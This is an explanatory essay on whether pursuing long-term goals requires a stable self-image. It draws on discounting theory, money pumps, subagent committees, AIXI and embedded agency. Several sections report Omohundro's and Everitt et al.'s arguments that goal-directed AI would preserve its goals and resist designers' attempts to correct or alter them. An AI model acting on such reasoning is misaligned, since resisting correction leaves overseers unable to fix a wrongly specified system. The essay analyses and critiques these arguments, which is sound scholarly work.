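# Does pursuing goals over time require a stable identity, or is the wish to be consistent one more urge?

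## The question and the meanings of "identity"

Some goals take years to reach, and an agent reaches them only if many choices, made in different moods and circumstances, are roughly consistent. Philosophers of action, psychologists, economists and researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, developed largely by AI-safety researchers) disagree about what makes those choices consistent. Some writers hold that nobody can pursue a goal for years without a stable picture of who they are, separate from their momentary impulses. Others reply that the wish to stay true to such a picture is itself a desire, with no more authority than any other. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "identity".

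A student intends to finish a three-year chemistry degree. With thirty teaching weeks a year and five working evenings a week, she has 450 evenings of work. On nearly all of them, something else at home is more attractive than the problem sheet, such as flatmates cooking or a half-finished series. She could skip any one of these evenings and still graduate, but she could not skip them all. What keeps her studying?

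She may want the degree on Tuesday about as much as she wanted it on Monday. She may know that her resolve fails at about nine o'clock, and so give her phone to a friend at eight. She may think of herself as a person who finishes things and find it hard to live with the evenings when she doesn't. Or she may dread telling her mother that she has dropped out. All of these could be true at once, and attributing her persistence to "her identity" would tell us very little about which of them kept her studying.

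### Urges and long-term goals

An urge is a motive that moves an agent by its present strength, such as hunger or the wish to scroll. A long-term goal is an outcome an agent works toward through many separate choices, most of them unrewarding in themselves. A student who enrolled because it sounded impressive and has not studied since may be able to describe a plan for her future, but she has no long-term goal in this sense because she is not working toward it.

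There is good reason to doubt that people can live by urges alone. The strength of an urge depends mostly on what is in front of the agent or what its body lacks, and the steps toward a distant outcome tend to have no urge attached to them. For example, people rarely feel an urge to renew a passport until they are at the airport and it is too late. Similarly, the student will badly want to know her thermodynamics on the morning of the examination in June, but she would have to learn it in November. If she acted only on the urges of the moment, and nothing connected her actions in November to the examination in June, she would not get the degree.

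This argument shows that urges left as they come don't add up to a degree, but not that whatever puts them in order must be something other than an urge. Urges can carry an animal to a distant outcome if something has ordered them. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn, presumably without deliberating about the winter, because natural selection ordered their urges. People don't inherit an urge to study thermodynamics, but they can create one. The student can join a study group whose company she likes, or tell her friends what grade she wants, so that slacking feels bad immediately. Her strongest urge that evening may well be to study. The wish to be consistent might be an urge that happens to pull in the same direction every evening.

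### Four things people call identity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, philosophers group largely independent questions under that name, and many discussions leave unclear which one they are about. Writing about long-term goals adds further meanings of "identity". The four that matter here are persistence, self-models, agreement among preferences, and self-images.

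Metaphysicians who write about identity ask about persistence, such as what makes the woman who collects a diploma and the student who enrolled one person rather than two. Most philosophers who have written on this since the early twentieth century answer with some form of psychological continuity, meaning that she inherits the student's memories, beliefs and so on. Others answer that she is the same living organism. Both answers address whether the student still exists, which is usually not what people mean when they talk about being "a different person". The psychologists Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone whose elderly relative has lost much of her mind. That person may say both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling any contradiction. The first remark is about how much the grandmother resembles the woman she used to be,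 while the second presupposes that she still exists.

A self-model is an agent's representation of itself, including where it is, what it can do, and what it will probably do later. The student's knowledge that she gets tired at nine is part of her self-model. A robot vacuum cleaner has a small self-model if it marks its own position on a map of the flat and returns to its dock when the battery runs low.

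An agent's preferences agree over time when its later choices carry out the plan it earlier judged best. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency. The student has it if, on Tuesday evening, she still prefers the problem sheet to the card game, as she did on Sunday when she drew up her timetable.

A self-image is the part of a self-model that the agent cares about living up to. *Self-Models and Self-Consistency*, a section of *The Emotion Machine* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, describes how people use traits such as tidiness to predict what they will do and to discard plans they would not follow through. A belief such as "I am tidy" can be used this way without being part of the self-image, which it joins only when the person would mind if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "characterization" for a similar idea, the usually small set of properties that someone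 takes to define her as a person. These properties can change during her life, and she may not even have them. For example, a man convinced that he is Napoleon may consider being an emperor central to his identity. An agent has a self-consistent identity when its self-image stays much the same over time and it tries to act in line with that image. Most of the dispute about long-term goals is over whether pursuing them requires such an identity.

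Something can have consistent preferences without having a self-image or remaining the same object. A thermostat set to 20 degrees responds to the temperature of the room in the same way in January as in March, so its preferences, in the thin sense in which it has any, are consistent over time. It represents nothing about itself, so it has no self-image. It doesn't even need to persist, because the heating would go on as before if the landlord replaced it overnight with another thermostat at the same setting.

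A chess program gets much further. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to estimate, for any board and any legal move, the chance of winning that the chess engine Stockfish 16 would assign. On each turn, the program plays the legal move with the highest score. It does not search ahead, and the network receives no record of the moves it has already made. The largest version nevertheless reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which counted as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was correct. Winning a game takes many moves, most of which bring no obvious gain, and the network scores positions by the same standard throughout. It has no self-image, and about the only trace of a self-model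 is that the input shows whose turn it is.

For play on Lichess, though, Ruoss and colleagues had to add two patches. One checked the history of the game, so that the program would not stumble into a draw by repeating a position. The other dealt with an odd weakness in games that were practically won. Every forced checkmate counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, however many moves away it was, so several moves could share the top score, and the program would drift from one winning plan to another and sometimes throw the win away. The remedy was to let Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed this. A fixed standard of evaluation was therefore not quite enough to finish the job. But what made up the shortfall was a little memory and a steady way of breaking ties, which is a long way from a sense of who one is. (It is fair to object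 that the program borrows its foresight. Stockfish searched ahead when it produced the training scores, so each score already reflects how the game is likely to end. No such number comes attached to an evening of chemistry.)

Suppose that severe amnesia strikes the student halfway through her second year. She loses a large part of her self-model, including what she was studying and how far she had got. When her sister says that she is not the same person, the remark presupposes that the student is still there to be described. A strict memory criterion, on which a past person is you only if you can remember something she experienced, might yield a different verdict. Philosophers have argued over much harder cases, such as that of a man who has Guy Fawkes's memories in place of his own. The student doesn't need to settle the question to continue her degree. She may still like chemistry and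 want to graduate, and she could recover some of the missing information from her notes.

A person can act against her self-image and despise what she does. A woman who plays slot machines most nights might still see herself as a careful mother, as she has for ten years. Every morning she resolves not to go back, yet she accurately predicts that she will be there on Friday. She remains the same person, with a good self-model and a steady self-image, but her preferences reverse every evening.

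Suppose instead that she gives up gambling and spends the next decade selling ruinous loans because she wants to pay off her house, though she finds the work contemptible. Her choices now fit together very well, but they do not fit the person she would like to be. A defender of identity may answer that she must also see herself as a provider, and perhaps she does. But the defender needs evidence for this besides her turning up for work. Otherwise, any steady conduct would prove that a self-image lay behind it.

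The four meanings are not wholly separable. A self-image is part of a self-model, so nothing can have a self-image without representing itself, however badly. Some writers would also tie persistence more closely to the rest. Behavioural economists often model one person as several selves, and must then say whose preference should count when the student at breakfast disagrees with the student at ten at night. Each of these selves is a temporal instance of her, meaning the agent at one moment, treated as a decision-maker in its own right. Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that an account of what it takes for a person to persist can inform the answer. It may well help settle which preference *ought* to win, but which one does win, and how, seems to be a separate question, since the student's evening could go exactly the same way whether she persists as an organism or as a stream of memories.

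### Three claims about what identity does

The constitutive claim is that nothing counts as an agent acting over time unless it has a unified identity. Korsgaard (1989) defends a version of it in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replying to Derek Parfit, who had questioned whether any deep fact makes a person now and a person later the same. She supposes for the sake of argument that he is right, but argues that she still has reasons to regard herself as the same rational agent as the one who will occupy her body in the future. These reasons are "not metaphysical, but practical". *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019), which compares her views with Kant's, restates this as the claim that anyone who is to follow a rational life plan has to think of herself as the same person throughout. This requirement is modest, because conceiving of oneself as one person is having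 a certain sort of self-model, and one could have that without any ideal to live up to.

The instrumental claim is that an identity is a useful tool for some agents, but that others can do without one. In *The Conservative Self*, a section of his earlier book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky explains selves by what they are for. He argues that to carry out a plan we must stop ourselves from abandoning it, and that one function of the self is to keep us from changing too fast. In *Ideals*, another section of the book, he makes the stronger claim that without enduring self-ideals we could never trust ourselves to carry out our plans. This seems to make a self necessary, at least for human beings. But if we explain the self by its function, another mechanism might serve that function in a different kind of agent, and Minsky's argument gives no reason to rule that out.

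The deflationary claim is that the wish to be consistent is one desire among others, with no special authority. This is counterintuitive because when people want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it, the wish seems to come from a better source than the urge. The AI-safety researcher Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, recalls a funder telling him that urges come from human nature while desires come from "reason". Byrnes thinks this is mostly wrong. In his account, both come from the brain's reward function, which makes some things feel good and others bad, although a particular part of it produces most of the desires that people endorse.

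The deflationary and instrumental claims can both be true, because an urge can also be something an agent needs. Hunger is an urge, but an animal that never felt it could starve beside its food. The student's wish to be someone who finishes things might likewise be an urge and also the only thing that gets her through the second year. The constitutive and instrumental claims cannot both be true, because if some agents do without an identity, then having one is not part of what it is to be an agent. One could in principle hold both the constitutive and deflationary claims by saying that nothing counts as an agent unless it has this particular desire. Few defenders of the constitutive claim would accept this, because they usually want the unity of the self to have some authority to overrule desires, and one more desire, even one that every agent must have, would not obviously have that authority.

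Different evidence bears on each claim. The constitutive claim is about what acting over time *is*, so no survey could refute it, but a counterexample could. The counterexample would be something that plainly pursues an end through a long series of choices and has no unified identity. Defenders of the claim may reply that such a thing does not really act. That reply is respectable if they can say what acting is without mentioning identity, but otherwise they have only told us how they use the word "act".

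The instrumental claim can be tested empirically. Studies could examine whether people with a firmer sense of themselves finish more of what they start, and whether people with hardly any such sense finish things by other means. According to BrainFacts' *Making Friends With Your Past and Future Selves*, people differ in how far they look toward their past and future selves, and feeling connected to the future self can influence choices about diet and saving for retirement. These findings are relevant, but feeling connected to a future self is different from having a self-image that one tries to live up to. People who save may also come to feel close to their future selves because they have been looking after them. Researchers can therefore learn more by changing the feeling and measuring the choices that follow than by finding a correlation between the two.

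Part of the evidence on the deflationary claim concerns where the wish for consistency comes from and whether it behaves like other desires, growing and fading with circumstances and losing to stronger ones. If the student's pride in finishing things fades whenever her friends stop admiring it, that supports the deflationary claim. But neither the source of a desire nor its strength settles whether it has authority. Her belief that seven times eight is fifty-six also depends on her brain and may also slip her mind when she is tired, yet nobody concludes that it is no better than a guess.

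## Preferences that agree over time, with no self-image involved

Economists and decision theorists can describe an agent that keeps to a plan for years without mentioning how the agent sees itself. In their models, whether the agent keeps to its plan depends on its preferences, such as how it weighs rewards at different delays or how it evaluates a change in its own goals. If these preferences agree over time, the agent needs no self-image to keep to its plans. Human preferences often conflict over time, so people may need something else to keep to theirs.

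### Discounting and preference reversals

Most people give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Psychologists often describe human discounting with the hyperbolic formula

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures the person's impatience, and V is what the reward is worth to that person now.

Suppose that k is 1 per day, and that a man can have either £50 on a certain day or £100 two days later. Ten days before the £50 is due, it is worth 50/11 = 4.55 to him, while the £100, which is twelve days away, is worth 100/13 = 7.69, so he plans to wait for the £100. One day before the £50 is due, each is worth 25, and after that he prefers the £50. On the day itself he takes it, because it is worth 50 and the £100 is worth only 100/3 = 33.3.

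This is a preference reversal, a predictable switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as the sooner one gets close. The man has learned nothing new about the money, and his formula hasn't changed. But two extra days matter more to him when he could have the smaller reward immediately, because they raise the bottom of the fraction from 1 to 3. When he has to wait ten days anyway, they only raise it from 11 to 13.

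Exponential discounting removes the reversal. An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for every day of delay. If the factor is 0.8, then on the day of the choice the £100 is worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64, which is more than 50. Ten days earlier, the discounter multiplies both values by 0.8 ten more times, which gives 6.87 for the £100 and 5.37 for the £50. The £100 is still worth 1.28 times as much as the £50, and this ratio is the same however far away the choice is.

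The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only way of discounting for delay that never gives an agent a reason to depart from its plan. Under exponential discounting, the weight on a delay of t days is a constant raised to the power t. Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period, knows exactly what he will want later, and can revise his plan at any moment. His best plan spreads the goods out so that a little more consumption would add the same discounted satisfaction on every date. When he reconsiders later, the remaining dates are closer, so he gives them new weights. He is sure to arrive at the same plan only if the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a single number, which keeps the proportions between dates the same. Only exponential discounting guarantees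 this whenever he reconsiders. In Strotz's example, 1957 and 1958 must have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956.

The condition applies only to the length of the wait. Strotz might value champagne more on 26 September, his birthday, than on other days. That extra weight is tied to the date and stays the same as the date approaches, so it causes no reversal. The chemistry student can care more about the week of her examination than about any other week and still be consistent, as long as she cared about it just as much in November.

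Strotz says that a man who drops yesterday's plan is "a different person with a new discount function", but the only difference he describes is that the discount weights have moved forward in time. The man could have the same memories and opinion of himself as the day before.

Pursuing long-term goals takes patience as well as preferences that agree over time. If the daily factor is 0.7, the £100 is worth only £49 to the exponential discounter on the day of the choice, so he consistently plans to take the £50 and always takes it. Even a factor of 0.8 is too low for a student to pursue a degree, because over three years it shrinks the value of graduating to practically nothing. She would need a factor of about 0.999, at which a degree three years away keeps roughly a third of its value. But patience, like consistency, is a property of her preferences and involves no view of who she is.

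Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a certain kind of concern for the future makes inconsistency unavoidable, so people's preferences can reverse even if they care about their later selves. They say a properly forward-looking person takes account of her overall well-being in every future period, not just the satisfaction she will get at each moment. Suppose that a woman's well-being on any day is that day's pleasure, plus 0.4 times her well-being the next day, plus 0.16 times her well-being the day after that, and so on, with the multiplier shrinking by a factor of 0.4 each day. Pleasure two days away then counts twice, once through her well-being on that day and once through her well-being tomorrow, which already includes looking forward to it. The weights on pleasure today and on the next three days are 1, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. The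 weight falls by 60% from today to tomorrow, but by only 20% each day after that.

If a pound buys one unit of pleasure, she takes £50 now over £100 in two days, because she values the £50 at 50 and the £100 at 32. A day earlier, she would have planned to wait, because she would have valued the £100 at 25.6 and the £50 at 20. Her preferences reverse because she cares about the whole well-being of her future self, so feeling close to one's later self doesn't guarantee agreeing with her.

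Strotz describes two things that people can do if they know their preferences will reverse. They can precommit, which means removing the tempting option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz himself chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Or they can plan consistently, which means rejecting any plan they would not follow through and choosing the best of those that remain. (People may also treat tonight's choice as settling a whole series of similar choices, which amounts to an agreement with their later selves.)

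Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure train them to act as if they discounted exponentially. He thought the training changes some people's tastes, while others merely learn to behave and occasionally lapse into splurges and binges. His support for this was mostly everyday observation, together with generalisations about poor families that few economists would now accept as evidence. His account leaves a possible role for self-image, because he says that adults instil frugality in children as part of building "character". A child taught this way may come to save because she thinks of herself as thrifty, and her self-image would then help make her preferences agree over time.

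### Money pumps

Other people can profit from someone whose preferences reverse. Suppose the man who discounts hyperbolically holds a voucher for the £50. Ten days before it is due, a trader offers to exchange it, for a fee of £1, for a voucher for the £100, which is due two days after the £50. The man accepts, since the exchange is worth 3.14 to him. When the £50 falls due, the trader offers to swap the vouchers back for another £1. The man accepts again because he now values the £50 at 50 and the £100 at 33.3. He has the voucher he started with and is £2 poorer.

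Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. The textbook version uses circular preferences. The AI researcher Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Whichever city he is in, he would pay to travel to another, and after three trips he is back where he began with less money. By his own standards, each trip was an improvement but the whole journey was a waste. The conclusion is that an agent can protect itself from such losses only by having preferences that aren't circular.

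Omohundro draws a stronger conclusion, citing a theorem that any agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. This requires more than avoiding circular preferences. The agent must also be able to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, and it is not obvious that an agent that can't do so will lose anything.

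Even the weaker conclusion holds only if the victim lacks foresight. If the man with the voucher had foreseen the second exchange, he would have refused the first. The pump also needs someone to operate it, and a woman with circular preferences among three restaurants could easily go her whole life without meeting anyone who exploits them for money. Omohundro grants that markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, though he expects a self-improving machine to look for its other weaknesses itself if this doesn't take too many resources.

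Where the money pump does work, the victim's preferences conflict over time, but he may still have a self-image. The man with the voucher may have thought of himself as a prudent saver for years. He may be ashamed after every exchange and still pay the next time. A short program that discounts exponentially at 0.8 a day would not exchange the £100 voucher back, even though it has no representation of itself. A defender of identity could reply that a self-image brings human preferences into line. This may be true of many people, but the money pump gives no reason to believe it, since the man would be equally safe if he had locked the £100 voucher in a drawer and given his sister the key.

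An agent can also be safe from money pumps without having a long-term goal. Someone who would rather stay in bed than do anything else has no circular preferences, so no trader can profit by leading him through a cycle of trades.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

In the examples so far, the agent always wants the same things and only the delays change. But over three years, the student could stop wanting to be a chemist. If she can influence what she will want later, does she have any reason to keep her present goal?

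In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that nearly all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to keep their goals. He calls this a "drive", a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. His reasoning applies to any agent that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and scoring those outcomes by its current goal. Such an agent would evaluate a change of goal in the same way. After the change it would pursue the new goal and probably serve the old one less well, so the change scores badly by the current goal, which is the only standard the agent has when it decides. It therefore leaves its goal alone, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to alter it. In a talk based on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. By its present standard, this would be worse than giving up on books, because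 its future self would work against what it now wants.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a machine that has the goal of producing paperclips and evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To compare the two, it needs a criterion, and the one it has is the number of paperclips. By that criterion its current goal is better, because keeping it would almost certainly lead to more paperclips.

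This works even if the machine does not value consistency. Its goal refers to paperclips, not to itself or its past. As with the thermostat, a replacement with the same goal would serve just as well. A woman who stays in chemistry because "that's who I am" has a different kind of motive. She might stay even if she knew she could do more for chemistry by leaving the laboratory to raise money for it.

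There are exceptions. An agent could have a utility function that rewards it for storing a different utility function. An agent short of memory might delete the parts of its goal that it never expects to use. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more interesting case, in which an agent adopts a real desire for costly revenge and lets others see it, to deter them from harming it. Omohundro's later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds a system so poor that it accepts payment for taking on the goal of promoting somebody's products. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, since others' actions may depend on its goals. In these strategic cases, the agent still uses its present goal to decide whether to allow the change, and it gives up part of that goal because it expects to achieve more of the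 rest.

*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes the claim that an AI system of a generic design could end up with Omohundro's drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim. The stronger claim depends on which designs people build, and we can't determine that by reasoning about ideal agents.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a difficulty for the related argument that agents with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves. Something that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve the whole set. The same difficulty applies to goal preservation, especially in people. A smoker wants cigarettes, but she also wants to be healthy and have more money. She might gladly take a pill that removed her craving, because losing it would better serve her current goals as a whole. Omohundro's argument therefore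 gives an agent a reason to protect its goals taken together, which is compatible with giving up any one of them.

### What the agent has to foresee

Omohundro's argument is informal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for some kinds of agent and fails for others. In one version of their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the utility function that the agent will use from the next step onwards. The agent may choose any utility function. It adds up the scores it expects from all future steps, discounted by a constant factor per step, so the model assumes exponential discounting.

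Their example is an agent that is rewarded for winning at chess and enters its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the agent wins 60 per cent of its games and scores 1 for each win. If it types the command, it will no longer care which moves it makes and will win only 5 per cent.

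Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Such an agent types the command because a guaranteed 1 is more than an average of 0.6 per game. They proved that this choice is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, because no other course of action can give it a higher total.

An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if changing itself could not affect them. It expects to win 60 per cent of its games whether or not it types the command, so it is indifferent and may wreck its own play for no reason.

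A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that its altered self would play badly. It compares 0.6 with 0.05 and leaves the command alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing as well as possible by its original utility function, it will go on doing so in every situation it actually reaches. The proof goes one step at a time. If an agent that currently chooses as well as possible adopted a new way of choosing that would do worse in some situation it might face next, its expected score would fall. It therefore adopts only a way of choosing that is just as good, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to calculate faster.

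In this model, an agent keeps its goal only if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees that a changed self would act differently. That foresight is a small piece of self-model, but it doesn't require a self-image. The utility functions score only what the agent does in the world and what it perceives, not whether it has modified itself, so a realistic agent cannot value staying as it is for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers don't need to build in a penalty for self-modification.

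Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since they define these agents as maximising the original score with the effects of self-modification included. They also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and they leave out changes that somebody else makes to it. Keeping the same goals can also be a defect. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

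People don't always judge the future by what they want now. The student may decide that she would be happy if she stopped caring about chemistry, and find this a good reason to stop. She is then reasoning like a hedonistic agent. Giving up an ambition for peace of mind is a familiar decision, and many people would call it wise. Human goals also drift without anyone deciding to change them, which Byrnes attributes to how the brain's reward system works.

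Goal preservation is also of limited help to an agent whose present preferences already conflict with those it will have tomorrow. In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, the AI-safety researcher Armstrong describes an agent with a long-term reward and a short-term reward, such as food or drugs, that loses value much faster with delay. Either reward alone would satisfy Strotz's condition, but the two together don't, because their relative value changes as time passes. Suppose the long-term reward keeps 0.99 of its value per day of delay and the short-term reward keeps only half. Ten days ahead, a treat worth 10 counts for about 0.01 and some work worth 2 counts for about 1.8, so the agent plans to work. On the day, it compares 10 with 2 and has the treat.

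Armstrong considers three ways to make this agent consistent. It could freeze its present weights, so that a treat ten days away would still count for about a thousandth of its value when the day came, which amounts to giving up treats almost entirely. It could discount both rewards at the same rate, but treats would then matter far more in its long-range plans than they did before. Or it could start from a story about itself as a certain type of person with certain indulgences. It would then choose new preferences that gave it roughly as many treats as it has now, or slightly fewer, and pursue them more efficiently.

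This last approach uses a self-image, but the other two would make the agent's preferences just as consistent, so the self-image only helps the agent choose *which* consistent preferences to have. One reader replied to Armstrong that freezing the weights seems right by definition, since an agent designing its successor should give it the goals it has now. This is Omohundro's argument, and few people would accept its consequence in their own case, a life with hardly any treats after the first fortnight.

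### Committees instead of a single set of preferences

Armstrong remarks that his model is a version of the idea that people consist of several subagents, smaller agents with their own goals. If so, perhaps an agent can be steady without a single set of preferences. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, argued for this in the essay *Why Subagents?*. He had been thinking about financial markets, which offer no easy way to extract free money, although no single utility function seems to describe them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell revisit the argument and explain why Wentworth changed his mind.

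A committee of two members, Ruth and Sam, accepts a change only if it makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Situation W is worth 1 to each of them, X is worth 3 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, and Y is worth 1 to Ruth and 3 to Sam. Starting from W, the committee will accept whichever of X and Y comes up first. It then stays there, because Ruth vetoes any move away from X and Sam vetoes any move away from Y. Every change the committee accepts raises the total of the two scores, so it can never return to where it started, and no trader can use it as a money pump.

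The committee has no preference between X and Y apart from its history. It keeps whichever it already has, so someone who watched it turn down Y when it had X would think it preferred X, and someone who watched the reverse would think it preferred Y. Its behavior is still steady, and neither Ruth nor Sam needs any idea of what sort of committee they are.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that such committees pass up gains. The three situations above are too simple to show this, because a single utility function describes them well enough if it gives W a score of 1 and both X and Y a score of 2. With a fourth situation, Z, worth 2 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, no utility function works. The committee prefers X to Z but has no preference between Z and Y or between Y and X, so Y would need the same score as both Z and X, while X would need a higher score than Z.

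Suppose the committee starts at Z half the time, with one chance to move to Y, and starts at Y the other half, with one chance to move to X. Ruth vetoes the move to Y and Sam vetoes the move to X, so Ruth averages 1.5 and Sam averages 2. If they had agreed beforehand to allow both moves, Ruth would average 2 and Sam would still average 2. The committee would end up at Y just as often as before, but at X instead of Z the rest of the time.

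If the chance to move from Y to X came up twice as often as the other chance, this agreement would leave Sam worse off. They could fix that by tossing a coin, when they sign, to decide whether Sam gives up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a random contract of this kind always exists when preferences have gaps like those around Y. They conclude that a committee that can sign contracts will tend to keep signing them until it acts like a single agent with one utility function.

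The contract makes the committee better off on average, but without it the committee was not losing anything it already had. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is a debate about whether this difference matters. One speaker argues that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but that there is no similar pressure against preferences that depend on history. The other answers that such preferences make a system pass up free gains, which is reason enough to get rid of them.

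A more serious difficulty is that the contract has to hold. When the committee is at Z and gets the chance to move to Y, Ruth loses a point by keeping her word. She would now like her veto back, much as the man with the voucher would like his £50. Unless something stops her from taking it back, the agreement collapses, so the committee can merge into one agent only if it already has some way to stick to a plan.

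Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof, and raise several problems with it themselves. The committee's members consider only the next move when they vote, but look far ahead when they sign a contract. This would make sense if a designer or natural selection had adjusted the committee in advance, but it is odd otherwise. The members must also have similar expectations about which chances will come up, or they may find no contract that both of them like. A committee does have good reason to settle on one set of preferences if it has foresight and a way of binding itself, but without them it can still carry on steadily, though it will miss some gains.

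Suppose the student wants to do well in both chemistry and violin, and turns down any change that would set either back. If she joins an orchestra in her first year, she will refuse a laboratory job that clashes with rehearsals. If she had taken the job first, she would have refused the orchestra. Her refusal to set back either pursuit, together with the order of the offers, explains these choices just as well as a wish to be true to the person she has become, unless she also minds the thought of no longer being a musician.

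## What a planner has to know about itself

Planning requires self-knowledge as well as steady preferences. A student who intends to study on Tuesday evening also has to know that she will be at home then, that she tires at about nine, and how often she keeps to her timetable. These facts are part of her self-model, and she could know them without caring what kind of person they make her.

### A planner with no model of itself

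AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised planner that needs no self-model. It is a mathematical definition that no real computer could run. At each step AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing what it receives. It discards those that don't fit the history so far and weights each of the rest by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 30-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward between now and a fixed final step.

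The value of an action depends on what AIXI does afterwards, so the formula assumes that AIXI will take the best action at every later step, given what it has observed by then. Within the theory this is always true, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and nothing can alter the formula. AIXI could therefore work toward a reward a million steps away without representing itself.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, and nothing in the game can harm him. He can model every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so events can damage her, and she can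 also improve herself. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, which makes it hard to say what choosing the best action means.

AIXI can't add itself to its list of hypotheses, because every hypothesis on the list is something a computer could calculate, at least approximately, and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if a second AIXI were part of the first one's environment, the true environment would not be on the list, and the proofs that AIXI performs well would no longer apply. AIXI also assumes that no event can change how it chooses, so a robot that reasoned this way would have no hypothesis in which a power cut stopped it from choosing.

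The most direct repair is for the agent to treat its own actions as more data to predict, produced by the same rules as its observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that this version can fail even in a very simple environment that just returns the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never become reliably right. An adversary has to pick those sequences, though, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one fixes the problem in any environment without randomness.

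They view the reflective AIXI variant more favourably. Its hypotheses include worlds containing agents like itself. It still needs unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own thinking. Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead and takes the action that seems best, given its forecast of what it will do afterwards. This forecast is a self-model, but it doesn't set a standard for the agent to meet.

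An agent smaller than the world may also act inconsistently over time. An agent that could hold every hypothesis would learn by ruling hypotheses out, which is roughly what Bayesian updating means. According to a standard argument in decision theory, any other way of learning makes an agent's actions on Monday conflict at least slightly with its actions on Tuesday. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent like Emmy has to learn in some other way. Suppose the student spends Monday evening on a chapter she expects in the examination. On Tuesday she learns nothing new, but she thinks harder about what the lecturer said and realises that the chapter can't come up. Monday's work is wasted, even though she still wants the same degree.

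### Predicting one's own later choices

People can't assume, as AIXI does, that they will always do the best thing later. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made this point with the case of Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. The result is worth 10 if he accepts and writes the review, 5 if he declines and somebody less qualified writes it, and 0 if he accepts and never writes it. He knows himself well enough to estimate a 30 per cent chance that he would write it if he accepted.

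Accepting is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so he should decline. He should accept only if the chance that he writes the review is above 50 per cent. If he made AIXI's assumption, he would expect to do the best thing after accepting, so he would value accepting at 10, accept, and usually end up with nothing.

Philosophers disagree about what he ought to do. Some hold that he should accept and write the review, since nothing prevents him and his own laziness shouldn't get him out of a duty. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. But even someone who thinks he ought to accept can agree that he gets the 10 only if he writes the review, so the 30 per cent matters for planning whether or not it excuses him.

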